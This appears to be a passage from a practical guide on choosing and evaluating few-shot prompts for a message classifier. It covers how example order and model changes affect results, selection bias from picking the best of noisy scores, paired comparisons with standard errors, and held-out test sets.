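Running the probes with the examples in a few orders helps to interpret a score near 50%. Suppose the original four-example prompt gets 26, 40 and 55 of the 80 calm messages right in three orders. The model then follows neither rule consistently, and one more example may be enough. If the prompt gets about 5 right in every order, the model is clearly following the rival rule, and the writer will probably need more than one extra example, or an instruction. The firm's repaired prompt gets between 71 and 74 right in all three orders.

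The order of the examples can also affect how much harm the unhelpful ones do. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 73% with the edited reviews in random positions and 58% with them at the end, nearest the query. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with them at the end, so a writer can't assume the last position is always the most influential.

### Running the same set on another model

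Direct evidence on whether a chosen set of examples works on another model is mixed and mostly old. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022) scored examples separately for different models and found that the scores for many pairs of models had little correlation, and that the models' lists of best examples had few entries in common. But four film reviews that had been selected for both GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter OPT model worked well on three models, with average accuracies of 87 to 90% over all 24 orders. Examples that Wang and colleagues chose with a model of under a billion parameters also helped models of up to 175 billion.

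More recent studies have tested the transfer of whole prompts or instructions:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and found that they usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less. A few did worse than the original prompt.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised system prompts between models on an entailment task. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same.
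- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

A good prompt will therefore probably keep some of its advantage when the writer changes models. The best number of examples may change too, as it did in the tests by Dikaios and colleagues.

Prompts trimmed to suit one model seem to transfer worse to others. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) describe a program they wrote that deletes parts of the examples for as long as a model's output stays the same. On the task of turning requests for Python code into logical formulas, the program could delete 65% of the text on average. With randomness in the output turned off, 22 of 30 transfers to another model gave usable output, and 8 matched the full prompt's results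 exactly.

The shortest versions transferred worst. Qwen 2.5 32B needed only about 63 tokens of examples, but they didn't work on any other model. The version for Gemma 2 9B had about 90 tokens and worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 97%. Alfageeh and colleagues tested only one prompt on one task, but the result fits the earlier warning that an example one model doesn't need may matter for another.

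The firm can reuse its probes on any model, because they depend only on the rules. Whenever it changes model or version, it should rerun them all, including those the old model passed easily, since the new one may favour a different rival.

### How much of a score is luck

With 250 development messages and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so two equally good prompts can easily score 78% and 83%.

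Picking the best of many prompts makes this worse, as it did with Li and Qiu's 640 random sets. Suppose 16 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. The highest score will be about 1.77 standard errors too high on average, or 84.5%. Testing all the prompts on the same messages reduces this bias, because a difficult batch lowers every score. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high on average instead of 4.5.

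*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias in systems where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. With 16 development items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out items, which the system had not used for selection. With 256 development items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

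Another test used a newer Qwen model and a starting instruction that already worked well. With 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Hu and Tang compared instructions, but the bias comes from selecting on a noisy score, so it should also affect sets of examples. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that the best score overstates performance more as the search covers more candidates.

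Small development sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out ones.

### Comparing prompts on the same messages

The best way to compare two prompts is to give them the same messages and look at where their answers differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language models generally. If the new prompt corrects $b$ of the old prompt's errors and makes $c$ new ones on $n$ messages, the gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

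$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the old prompt gets 200 of 250 messages right and the new one gets 210, a gain of 4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different messages gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gain could well be chance. But if the new prompt corrected 14 errors and made 4 new ones, comparing the prompts message by message gives a standard error of only 1.7 points. Equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If the new prompt corrected 30 errors and made 20 new ones, the standard error is 2.8 points, and equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

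Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may answer the same message differently in different runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with around 50% accuracy typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to 2 to 4. However, repeated runs can't make up for missing kinds of message, since a hundred runs on ten calm messages still cover only those ten.

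To get an unbiased final figure, the firm should set aside another batch of labelled messages at the start and use it only once, after making all its choices. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the model doesn't learn from the development set, because choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data biases the score. If the firm changes the prompt after seeing the final result, it needs a new batch. It should also keep back some probes for the same reason.

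The final test set has to be reasonably large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 held-out items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### The labels that a few-shot prompt really uses

If the firm uses 250 labelled messages to choose a prompt containing five others, the prompt requires 255 labelled messages in total. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that not counting the labels used to choose prompts had made language models look better at learning from a few examples than they were.

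"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how well one can choose a prompt using only five examples. Nine versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 completed facts such as a person's birthplace, and the prompts to choose from were about 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact. One selection method, cross-validation, hid each example in turn and measured how well the model predicted it from the other four. Another, based on minimum description length, measured how well the model predicted each example from those before it. Both methods averaged their results over all 120 orders of the examples.

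The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation had about a 56% chance of beating the average wording, and a 27% chance of choosing one about 13% worse. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help. The comparison may be slightly too harsh, because the best wordings seem to have been identified using the same test questions that measured their accuracy, so some of their lead was probably luck.

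The models in this study are long outdated, but Hu and Tang's results show that choosing based on a few labels is still unreliable. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every label used for any decision, reporting all the prompts tried, and ideally running the final test only once. They also note that someone with many labelled examples might do better to train a model on them.

The firm has an advantage over Perez and colleagues' selection methods because its staff know the rule. They can write as many labelled probes as they like to test for specific rival rules. But messages written for a test may differ from real ones, so the firm still needs a sample from its inbox to estimate everyday accuracy.

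### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good accuracy on ordinary messages, poor accuracy on one kind of probe | A rival disagrees with the target only on that kind | Add an example of that kind and test again with new probes |
| Within one kind of probe, some groups are nearly all right and others nearly all wrong | The model uses a feature missing from the list | Find what the wrong ones share and add an example that contradicts it |
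| Nearly all errors go to the same label, whatever the kind of message | The model favours that label | Balance the labels and change the order of the examples |
| Few answers change when the labels are swapped | The model relies on the label words or the instruction | Use neutral labels and check the instruction for hints |
| About half the answers change when two labels are swapped | The model is guessing | Repeat each label, describe the rule, or try a stronger model |
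| Results improve without a particular example | Its label is wrong, or it suggests another rule | Check the label, then rewrite or replace the example |
| Results stay the same without a particular example | Another example does the same job, or the test lacks the messages it affects | Check the list of rivals before deleting it |
| Answers to probes change with the order of the examples | The model is undecided between two rules | Add an example that contradicts the rival |
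| The rival survives several examples that contradict it | The model has a strong preference for it | State the rule in the instruction |
| The prompt works on one model and fails on another | The new model favours a different rival | Run all the probes on the new model and repair the set |
| The final test score is well below the development score | The writer chose the best of many noisy scores | Report the final score, and next time use more messages or fewer candidates |
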